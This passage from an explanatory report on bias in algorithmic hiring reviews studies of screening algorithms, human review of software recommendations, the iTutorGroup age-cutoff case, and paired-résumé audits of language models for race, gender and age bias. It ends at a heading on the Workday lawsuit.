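The bonus should matter most when the applicants change. In a simulation, Li and colleagues steadily raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until every one of them would have been hired if interviewed. Both models eventually learned this, but the supervised model took much longer because it initially selected so few Black applicants. When the researchers instead lowered the simulated quality of Black or Hispanic applicants, the bonus model soon selected fewer of them, though it kept selecting a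 small number to continue learning.

### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The algorithms often chose people whom the recruiters had rejected. Nobody knows how those people would have done, so Li and colleagues estimated it in three ways.

The simplest method uses only people who were interviewed. Li and colleagues trained another model to imitate the recruiters and used it to give each interviewee a "human" score. They then compared the top half of each ranking. Where the human and supervised rankings disagreed, 17 percent of the supervised model's picks were hired, against 7 percent of the picks based on the human score. The bonus model's advantage was similar. But recruiters get no credit in this comparison for any hopeless applicants they had already turned away.

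Li and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to extend their estimates to all applicants, which produced the 32 and 27 percent in the table. Weighting fails if recruiters act on unrecorded information, but comparing strict and lenient screeners gave no sign that they did. Li and colleagues also found that recruiters had some chance of picking each kind of applicant the algorithms chose.

The remaining method uses borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient screener. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 percent more people than one at the 25th. Among borderline applicants, those with above-median supervised scores were hired 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for those with below-median scores. For the bonus model, the figures were 8.5 and 6.3 percent.

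These gaps are much smaller than the weighted estimates, partly because everyone in the comparison was a borderline case. The margins of error are wide enough that the gaps could be due to chance. The evidence for better hires therefore comes mostly from the other two methods. The evidence on who would lose out is stronger. Black and Hispanic people made up 14 percent of the borderline applicants with low supervised scores and 4 percent of those with high scores.

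Using old records also limited what the models could learn. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre majors, of whom recruiters had interviewed only five. The model can be retrained only on the results of those five. If they were better than the other 45 in ways their files don't show, the model will overrate theatre majors and keep selecting too many. The screener comparison makes this unlikely here, but only a live trial could rule it out.

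An applicant who gets hired may also not do the job well. Li and colleagues could compare scores with performance ratings for only 180 employees. Those who scored highly on the model that imitated the recruiters were less likely to get a top rating, while the two algorithms' hiring scores had no clear relationship with ratings. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and included only people who had passed every stage of hiring.

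### An algorithm that overrode the screeners

Cowgill's algorithm did affect real decisions. A large multinational company used it for software engineering jobs at one location. Its developers trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. For each application, it used more than a million variables, including education, past employers and how often particular words appeared.

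The algorithm predicted who would receive an offer. The developers ignored that screeners had rejected many applicants before any interview, so those applicants counted as failures. In the insurer example, using offers as the label led the algorithm to reproduce the screeners' bias.

The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went to the human screeners as usual. Interviewers and candidates did not know about the experiment. The company made an offer to anyone who met its standard, so an offer to one candidate did not take a place from another.

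Screeners chose to interview about half of the candidates sent to them. The automatic interviews raised that share by about 30 percentage points, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The additional interviews went to people whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected. Cowgill estimated how often those people passed:

pass rate = (difference in offers per candidate) ÷ (difference in interviews per candidate).

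The answer was 37 percent. With 400 candidates in each half, that means about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers. Cowgill reports that these people were 14 percent more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. About 87 percent of those who received an offer accepted it, some 15 percent above the average for the comparison group. (The paper's abstract puts this advantage at 18 percent.)

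Those who joined the company were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The measure, lines of code added and deleted, is crude, although colleagues reviewed every change. In interviews, the algorithm's picks had scored no higher than the screeners' picks on general aptitude, but higher on leadership and cultural fit.

No direct replication of either study appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), reports a field experiment on interviews that candidates record alone and AI then assesses. The results suggest that AI detects soft skills and potential that recruiters overlook, which is consistent with Cowgill's findings on leadership and cultural fit.

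### What Cowgill found about unconventional candidates

According to Cowgill, the gains came from candidates whom recruiters tended to pass over: those who had attended non-elite colleges, had no work experience, lacked an employee referral or had unusual credentials. He also reports that the algorithm increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. The latest version of the paper appears to be a draft from March 2020, and Cowgill lists the study among his working papers. The draft does not include the size of the gain for each kind of candidate, because its section on those differences is blank.

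The design also limits what these results can show about exclusion, because the algorithm could only add interviews. The roughly 39,000 applicants with scores below 10 percent still went to human screeners, so a low score did not hurt their chances. An employer that used the same scores to reject people might turn away many unconventional candidates, which the experiment would not have detected.

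Cowgill warns against using an algorithm's weights alone to judge whom it benefits. A model may subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced candidates, if the screeners it overrides penalise inexperience even more. In his experiment, the algorithm's weight on a characteristic often had the opposite sign from its effect on people with that characteristic.

### How inconsistent recruiters can help a model learn

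Cowgill argues that even if the label passes on recruiters' bias, the algorithm could have helped people they disfavoured because recruiters are inconsistent. Their decisions shift with their mood, the weather or a sports result, and each lapse works like a small accidental experiment.

In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate. The stronger type passes interviews with probability p₁ and the weaker type with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type and picks the stronger one only a fraction q of the time, where q is at most one half. Candidates the recruiter does not pick count as failures. The algorithm therefore learns a score of q × p₁ for the stronger type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker, and always selects the type with the higher score.

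Suppose that the stronger type passes 60 percent of the time and the weaker type 30 percent.

| How often recruiters pick the stronger type | Learned score, stronger type | Learned score, weaker type | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Always the weaker type |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | Always the weaker type |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Always the stronger type |

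The algorithm favors the stronger type only when q exceeds p₀ ÷ (p₀ + p₁), which is one third in this example. Below that threshold, it does more harm than the recruiters, because it gives the stronger type no interviews, while they gave it 20 percent. Above the threshold, the algorithm corrects the recruiters' choice but still understates the difference between the types. The stronger type is twice as likely to pass, but its score is only a third higher.

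The formula also implies that if both types are equally good, the algorithm will always select the one that recruiters prefer, because selecting the other would require q to exceed one half. Inconsistency therefore helps a disfavoured type only if that type is better than the favoured one. The algorithm would not treat older and younger applicants equally merely because they were equally able, but it might still learn that older applicants with a certain specialism are excellent, because a "type" can be any combination of recorded features.

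The argument assumes that recruiters' lapses are random and unrelated to how good a candidate is. Rambachan and Roth assume nearly the opposite, that recruiters' private impressions help predict success. The argument also assumes that interviewers are fair. If interviewers in the example failed half of the stronger candidates who deserved to pass, the algorithm could not learn to prefer the stronger type, however inconsistent the recruiters were.

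An employer could easily choose the wrong training data, because a model can reproduce the decisions of biased but perfectly consistent recruiters almost exactly and will look very accurate. If the recruiters are inconsistent, the model fits the old data less well but can learn more from it. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) adds that experts' decisions may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

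The experiment offers only limited support for this explanation. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters rarely picked but judged inconsistently. The section of the draft meant to present this evidence is also blank.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that inconsistency among screeners may not be enough. Their company's screeners varied widely in leniency, yet the supervised model still selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The uncertainty bonus experiments deliberately, by favoring applicants whose outcomes are harder to predict, instead of relying on accidental differences between screeners. Cowgill himself says such methods use randomness far more efficiently than human quirks do.

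### What the studies measured about age, education and pregnancy

Neither study reports results by age. The appendices to a 2024 version of the paper by Li and colleagues describe the data behind the models' 106 features but list neither age nor graduation year. They do list the number of previous jobs, which probably rises with age, but the study does not examine whether it acted as a proxy for age. Cowgill found gains for candidates without work experience, but most of them were probably young, so we can infer little from this about a 55-year-old with decades of experience.

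Both studies used extensive data on education, but neither tested what happens to people without degrees. Every job in Li and colleagues' data required a bachelor's degree, and 69 percent of applicants had a graduate degree. Li and colleagues do not break down the algorithms' selections by level of education. Cowgill's finding concerns graduates of less prestigious colleges, who would pass a degree filter.

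Neither study recorded pregnancy or reported results for gaps in employment. In both, the algorithms selected more women, but they could have done so while excluding pregnant applicants.

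## Recruiters and software screening the same candidates

Cowgill's algorithm sent some engineers to interview regardless of what recruiters thought of them, but most employers keep a person involved. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. How much human review protects applicants depends on whether the reviewer sees the people the software marked down and judges them differently.

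### Recruiters and a matching model at a Danish job portal

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, they have first been shown a list of 100 people recommended by a matching model. They can check this list before searching by hand, or skip the list. The search results hide names, photos, genders and dates of birth.

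The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for 21,695. For each month, Kaya and Bogers calculated a version of the impact ratio, the share of women with CVs online whom recruiters contacted divided by the same share for men. It exceeds 1 when recruiters contact women at a higher rate than men. For the software alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the model's top picks.

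| Arrangement | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top picks, no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiter searching by hand, list skipped | 0.81 |
| Recruiter who checked the list, everyone contacted | 0.85 |
| – people contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| – people found by hand afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairest, and that seeing the list improves the search that follows. The second conclusion is doubtful because recruiters chose which lists to check, often according to a job's industry or difficulty. The software's top picks had a ratio of 0.71 on the checked jobs and 0.70 on all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the skipped ones. The checked jobs were therefore already about 0.03 closer to parity before a recruiter did anything, and that could explain most of the 0.04 gap between the combination and searching by hand. (The paper's text puts this gap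 at 0.063, but the averages in its own table differ by 0.041.)

A comparison within the checked jobs avoids this problem. In those jobs, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Recruiters at Jobindex reduced the software's gender gap.

The recruiters may have done so by looking more closely. When they searched by hand, the ratio was 0.69 among the CVs they saw in the results and 0.81 among the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that the recruiters may have been consciously or unconsciously aiming for a more diverse list.

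The ratio compares contacted people with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job. Comparisons within occupations vary widely: 0.59 for electricians, 0.87 for nurses and midwives, and 1.39 for executives and board members. Jobindex also doesn't learn whom the employers hired.

### Why a balanced shortlist may not balance hiring

Some employers set their software to shortlist equal numbers of men and women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that the effect on hiring depends on how closely the software's criteria resemble the hiring manager's.

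Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply to the insurer, and ability is spread the same way in both groups. The software shortlists the 50 highest-scoring men and the 50 highest-scoring women. An unbiased manager then hires the 20 people she rates best.

| Manager's criteria | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the software's | 15 | 5 |
| Unrelated to the software's | about 10 | about 10 |

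The software had to accept the top half of the women to fill their 50 places, but only the top sixth of the men. A manager who uses the same criteria as the software ranks the extra women at the bottom and hires the same 20 people she would have chosen from all 400 applicants. If her criteria are unrelated to the software's, the women's lower software scores don't affect her ranking, and she hires about as many women as men.

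Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove this for the cases in between. They give each applicant one score from the software and another from the manager, and call the correlation between the two scores θ. As θ rises from 0 to 1, the share of women among those hired falls from one half to what it would have been without balancing.

They estimated θ from 799,108 applications to eight US technology companies. The records contained only yes-or-no decisions, so they trained one model to predict the screeners' decisions and another to predict the managers'. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation was higher for finance and accounting jobs (0.49) than for legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because résumés show technical skills better than social ones.

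A simulation tested balanced shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31 percent of applicants, 50 percent of the shortlist and 41 percent of finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, the shares were 23, 50 and 36 percent. Balancing helped, but managers' choices removed about half of the gain. The simulation assumes that managers would not change how they judge women after learning that the shortlist was balanced.

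Training a model on managers' decisions makes its judgments as similar to theirs as possible, which makes a balanced shortlist less effective even if the managers are unbiased. It also gives the employer less new information about each candidate. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this raised the share of women hired more than any other method they tried, with little loss of quality.

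### Two biased screens in a row

The manager in that example was unbiased. If both screens are biased, using different criteria can make the outcome worse. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply, and the recruiter screens them before the tool does. On their own, the recruiter and the tool would each pass 60 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older group.

| Tool's criteria | Younger people left | Older people left | Overall impact ratio | Impact ratio among people the tool scored |
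|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the recruiter's | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the recruiter's | 36 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two biases multiply if the recruiter and the tool use unrelated criteria. If they use the same criteria, the tool rejects nobody, because the recruiter has already removed everyone it would have rejected. Checking only the people the tool scored would again hide the disparity, this time including the tool's own bias.

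When employers use similar screens, someone who applies to several of them is more likely to be rejected by all. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants on unrelated grounds, an applicant has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all ten, but the chance rises to 1 in 2 if they all use the same criteria. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and the equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 15 percent. The researchers also reran the algorithms to see how each person would have fared at every position, and found that applicants would need to apply widely to be sure of reaching a human.

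### How closely people follow biased recommendations

Official guidance, including the European Union's AI Act, favours human oversight of hiring tools. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased tool. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online survey platform and asked them to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst.

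In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose. Anyone who picked only qualified candidates had to choose either both white men and one nonwhite man, or one white man and both nonwhite men.

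The first round had no recommendations. The other three had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. Severely biased recommendations included candidates of only one race. After exclusions, 1,526 rounds remained. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

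| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices were almost exactly as biased as the recommendations when the bias was moderate, and only slightly less biased when it was severe. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor moved towards them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand appeared to make choices about 13 percent less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

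The study's design probably encouraged people to follow the software. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could use a recommendation to break the tie without passing over anyone better. A reviewer who saw a clearly better candidate might resist more. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and each saw only a few recommendations. An employer's reviewer might notice a pattern after several hundred, but would have to pay some attention to who was missing.

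### When AI scores narrowed a gender gap

Following the software can also reduce human bias. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job and had 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, evaluate the applicants. Each worker read the interview answers and short profiles of two men and two women, and scored each applicant from 0 to 100.

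Evaluators who saw applicants' names gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6, a gap of 2.9. Among evaluators who saw no names, the gap was 0.2 points, which suggests that knowing an applicant's gender caused the difference. A third group saw both the names and a score from a commercial AI tool. In that group the gap was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The tool had scored men and women about equally.

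When these evaluators saw the tool's scores, their own average fell from 73 to 56, towards the tool's average of 31, but only 8 percent of their scores were within five points of the tool's. The change was clearest among evaluators who believed that men are better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without AI scores, but the difference nearly disappeared when they saw the AI scores.

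The evidence that AI scores narrowed the gap is weaker than these averages suggest, because the difference between the 2.9-point and 1.1-point gaps was not statistically significant. The difference was significant only near the top of the range, among the applicants most likely to be hired.

Both experiments suggest that reviewers shift their judgments towards the software's. The effect on a disfavoured group therefore depends largely on whether the software is less biased than the reviewers. Avery and colleagues calculate that their tool would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less diversity than using no AI. They assume that evaluators would give biased scores as much weight as neutral ones.

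### Human review before and after the tool

A recruiter who screens applicants before the tool does cannot correct the tool's mistakes. The tool also cannot reinstate anyone the recruiter rejected, so applicants can be rejected at either stage.

An early screen can also change who applies. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023), a theoretical paper, argues that a screen placed before a test interferes with candidates' decisions about whether to apply. In the web developer experiment, Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would assess their interview answers and others that a hiring team would. Women's application completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and men's was 13 points lower.

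Human review after automated screening can work as a safeguard, but only if the reviewer can reach the people the software marked down. Jobindex's recruiters could search the whole database, and the people they found outside the recommended list had the ratio closest to parity. A recruiter who opens only the top-ranked files can only remove people from the software's selection.

Wilson's participants could read every résumé and still followed the recommendations, so a reviewer needs more than access. She also needs time and a view of her own, which she can preserve by scoring candidates before she sees the software's results. In a 2026 study by Avery and colleagues, recruiters and an AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The shortlists based on the AI scores contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from underrepresented racial minorities.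 An employer that collects only a recruiter's reaction to the AI score would not see how far the recruiter's own score differs from it.

A reviewer with a veto can also undo good decisions, as the screeners in Cowgill's experiment would have done if the algorithm had not overridden them.

### Age, pregnancy and education

These studies mainly measure gender and race. The arithmetic of successive screens applies to any group, but the measured effects may not extend to other groups. Wilson's participants followed recommendations both for and against white candidates, so they might also follow a tool that scored older people lower. They might follow it even more readily if they thought age or a missing degree was a legitimate reason to reject someone, but the experiment did not test this.

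Kaya and Bogers leave age to future research. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender in 2021, and the researchers could infer gender from first names, but age much less reliably. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2024 study by Christopher Harris, which found that combining human review with bias-correcting software reduced disparities between age groups in the selection of interviewees.

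The software and the manager may screen people without degrees in unusually similar ways, because both can read the same line on the résumé. If both favour graduates, putting more non-graduates on the shortlist may change few hires. By contrast, a résumé rarely mentions pregnancy, but an interviewer may see or hear that a candidate is pregnant, so a human review after the software's screen could introduce discrimination based on information the software didn't have.

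## Age: a coded cutoff and cues in the résumé

Software can exclude older applicants even if it isn't trained on recruiters' past decisions. iTutorGroup, three linked companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online from home to students in China. The EEOC (2023) alleged that iTutorGroup programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that this excluded more than 200 qualified applicants.

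### How an applicant exposed the rule

The online form asked for a date of birth. Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, gave her real one in early 2020, and the software rejected her immediately. According to HR Dive's summary of the EEOC's complaint, she applied again about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. She took the matter to the EEOC, which sued in May 2022 after trying to settle out of court.

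Under the *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023), iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to people it had allegedly rejected for their age in March and April 2020, or about $1,800 each if shared among 200 people. The company may no longer ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, although it can ask whether someone is over 18. It had already stopped hiring US tutors, so many of the other terms apply only if it starts again. It would then have to invite the rejected applicants to reapply, interview everyone who did, and explain to the EEOC why any of them didn't get an offer. The decree lasts until at least September 2028.

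iTutorGroup denied everything. It also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the federal age discrimination law does not protect. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the two sides planned to gather evidence on that question first and on the software's rejections later. They settled before the later stage, so what we know about the software comes from the EEOC's allegations. (Even the limits vary slightly between documents. The decree describes them as "over" 55 and 60, which would spare a woman of exactly 55.)

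Many people called this the EEOC's first lawsuit over artificial intelligence in hiring. Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for birth dates and software that rejected people above an age limit, which requires no machine learning. Because such software has no training data, it can't inherit or reverse bias from that data.

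The rule was also unusually easy to expose, because it depended on one field and produced an immediate result. If a model had lowered Pincus's score by six points because of her age, she might have received the same rejection email both times, or no reply at all. Applicants rarely see their scores, which is also a difficulty in the lawsuit against Workday.

### Age without a date of birth

Even if questions about birth dates are banned, a tool can pick up age from proxies such as graduation year. If an applicant deletes that year, the date of her first job reveals nearly as much. Employers and software can also use age cues that involve no dates.

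A cap on experience is a fixed rule that tracks age only loosely. If the insurer advertises for a claims handler with three to seven years' experience, the rule excludes the 52-year-old applicant described earlier, who has twelve. Someone who starts this work at 22 will exceed the cap before turning 30, but a 50-year-old who moved into claims four years ago meets the requirement.

A model trained to predict past recruiters' decisions can give weight to graduation year. If those recruiters mostly advanced recent graduates, the model might subtract half a point for every year since graduation. In 2026, a 1996 graduate would lose 15 points and a 2020 graduate 3. Deleting the graduation year and retraining the model can shift much of that penalty to total years worked.

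Listing dated skills can lower an applicant's score if the screening tool averages across skills. Suppose a tool rates each listed skill's relevance to the job from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings. A younger applicant lists four current skills, each rated 0.8, and scores 0.80. An older applicant lists the same four and another four from earlier jobs, each rated 0.3. Her score is 0.55, although she can do everything the younger applicant can. A tool that averaged only each person's four highest-rated skills would score them equally.

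With a language model, there may be no weight to inspect, and removing the obvious cues may not help much. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, found that language models could still infer race and gender accurately from job applications stripped of names, pronouns and similar clues. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave nine models résumés that differed only in a passage about community activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76 percent of the time. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 percent across models. Neither study tested age, but a work history probably reveals age more directly than hobbies reveal ethnicity.

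### How paired résumé tests work

Pincus had in effect run a paired résumé test with a single pair. In such a test, researchers submit résumés that differ in one characteristic and compare how an employer or a model treats them. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades, and the method is easy to apply to language models, which can assess thousands of résumés in a day.

Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and a few other details to make eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They asked language models to rate each version from 1 to 5. As a check, they also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched what was intended. Most models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black,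 Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ratings themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

If a tool advances 30 percent of younger applicants and 20 percent of older ones, an impact ratio doesn't show whether the gap comes from the tool or from differences between the two groups. A paired test rules out those differences because the versions of the résumé are equally qualified, but it detects only the effect of the cue that the researchers changed. A tool that deletes names before scoring will pass a test that changes only names, but it may still penalise a group through other information in the file.

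Age is harder to test than race or gender. A researcher can signal race or gender by changing the name and leaving the rest of the résumé alone. But changing the graduation year from 2020 to 1996 adds 24 years to account for. If the researcher fills them with jobs, the two versions differ in experience as well as age. If not, the older version has either a long gap or surprisingly little experience.

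### When a forced choice creates the disparity

Many tests require a model to pick one of two résumés. Chen and Xiao found that this requirement can produce a disparity by itself. They wrote 20 strong résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section headed "Additional Information". When they prohibited ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. The models also tended to favour résumés that included the extra section. The other groups' selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times that of Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths benchmark.

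When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. Scoring each résumé separately gave a similar result, with any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

A model can select far fewer older applicants even when it scores them the same as younger ones. Suppose it gives both applicants the same score in each of 100 older-younger pairs but, when it has to choose one, picks the younger 72 times. The ratio of the older group's selection rate to the younger group's is 28 ÷ 72, or 0.39. An employer that used the same scores but interviewed everyone above a pass mark would treat both groups identically.

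A ranking has to put equally good applicants in some order. If an employer interviews only the top 50 of 400 applicants and its tool consistently ranks the younger of two equals first, older applicants near the cutoff will lose interviews. Forcing a model to choose between two equally good résumés may therefore be a reasonable test of a ranking tool, but it is a poor test of a tool that scores people against a fixed standard. Showing each pair in both orders addresses the model's preference for the first résumé but still forces it to break ties.

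### Fourteen models, three years apart

The age of the model matters too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The models saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to advance that person to a phone screen, so they never had to choose between applicants. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real job advertisements, and the applicants in a pair differed only in whether their names sounded Black or white.

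GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced the white applicant alone in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants. It gave both applicants the same answer in the other 94 percent of pairs. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

The gender results changed in the same way. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models tested on gender, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. One of those two, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, also showed no clear racial gap.

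Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. Post-training is the stage at which developers teach a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. A single model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general, but the results are a good reason not to judge a current tool by an old test. They don't show whether how models treat age also changed, because both applicants in each pair were the same age.

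### Agreeing with statements about older workers

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models about age directly. Each model responded to the statement "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers" and to its mirror image, with "older" and "younger" swapped. The researchers repeated each statement 30 times in each of twelve languages and scored the answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". A model's lean is then

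lean = (score on the pro-younger statement − score on the pro-older statement) ÷ 2.

A negative result means a lean towards older workers. Four of the ten models show the range.

| Model | "Younger workers benefit organizations more" | "Older workers benefit organizations more" | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | −0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | −0.28 |
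| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | +0.07 |

Nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers. According to the abstract, all ten did, but MiMo V2 Flash leaned the other way, by too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the differences were small.

Eight of the ten models Guey and colleagues tested disagreed with both the statement favouring younger workers and the statement that older workers benefit organizations more. Gemini 3 Flash was almost evenly divided on the second statement, and only LLaMA 4 Maverick agreed with it. Guey and colleagues describe most models as weakly endorsing the second statement, but their own averages are only possible if most models disagreed with it. For most of the models, then, "leaning towards older workers" means rejecting the statement about younger workers somewhat more firmly than the one about older workers.

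Even a strong lean would be weak evidence of how a model ranks résumés. The statements mention age openly and prompt for a general opinion, and post-training may well have taught models which opinions are acceptable. A résumé includes a graduation year among dozens of other details, without prompting for an opinion about age. A model, like a person, can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still give a 1996 graduate a lower score.

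All ten models in the study leaned towards the view that candidates with employment gaps perform as well on the job as those without, although Guey and colleagues know of no published study that has established this. This suggests that the models' answers partly reflect which opinions are considered acceptable. Guey and colleagues caution that they measured responses to propositions, not behaviour in a hiring process.

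### Changing the graduation year

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of age bias. The researchers built 760 pairs of applicants for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. In each pair, they changed one applicant's name and graduation year and left the other applicant unchanged. The graduation year implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Ten models with freely available weights had to choose one applicant from each pair to call back. Each model judged every version of a pair 20 times, ten with the applicants in each order. The researchers tested both the base and post-trained versions of each model.

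Every post-trained model called back older applicants less often than younger ones, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training worsened the result for older applicants in eight of the ten models, and lowered their chances by about 3.6 points across all ten. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. Post-training slightly raised the chances of Black and female applicants, but much of that shift came from a few models. Developers' efforts to correct models on race and gender don't seem to protect older applicants.

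Bone and colleagues could look more closely at Olmo 3 because its developer publishes versions from intermediate stages of training. The age penalty grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. That stage also most improved the model's ability to pick the applicant whose skills and background suited the job. The researchers do not know which examples were responsible.

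Forced choices may have inflated these gaps. The base models faced the same forced choices, which makes the comparison before and after training more reliable, though not fully. A base model that chooses almost at random will show little bias, and training that makes its choices more consistent could reveal a bias it already had. Greater consistency can't be the whole explanation, because some models' racial gaps shrank. Gemma 3's went from 7.1 points against Black applicants to 0.2.

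The older and younger versions of an applicant had the same job titles and skills, so a 1995 graduate could have the same record as someone who graduated in 2020. A model might score the older version lower because the career seems to have stalled, which an employer could reasonably care about. The experiment shows that the graduation year alone affects the choice, but few real 53-year-olds have such a résumé, so the penalty for a typical older applicant could be larger or smaller.

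The age penalty was small compared with the effect of qualifications. In the post-trained models, measures of how well applicants matched the job explained 16.5 percent of the variation in callbacks, while race, gender and age together explained 1.6 percent. But a small penalty matters more when many employers use tools that share it. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. The overall rate was higher for the post-trained models (17.3 percent) than for the base models (5.6 percent), mostly because the post-trained models agreed more about who was qualified.

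### Older men and older women

An average for all older applicants can hide a difference between men and women. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, a 2025 Nature study by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, used résumés that ChatGPT generated and rated. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT rated older male applicants as more qualified and presented women as younger and less experienced. If a woman uses a chatbot to draft her résumé, it could understate her career before any employer's tool scores it. The preference for older men contrasts with the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found, which suggests that whether a model favours or penalises older applicants depends on the model and the task.

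Real selection data show a similar split. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that applicants aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate and those aged 16 to 25 the lowest. But in the older group, the agency shortlisted 13.3 percent of men and 10.4 percent of women, the widest gender gap in any age group and an impact ratio just below 0.8. Because these are raw rates, differences in qualifications could account for some of the gap. A check by age alone would have missed it. iTutorGroup's alleged age limits were also stricter for women, and would have automatically rejected a 57-year-old woman but not a man of the same age.

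## Age: the lawsuit against Workday

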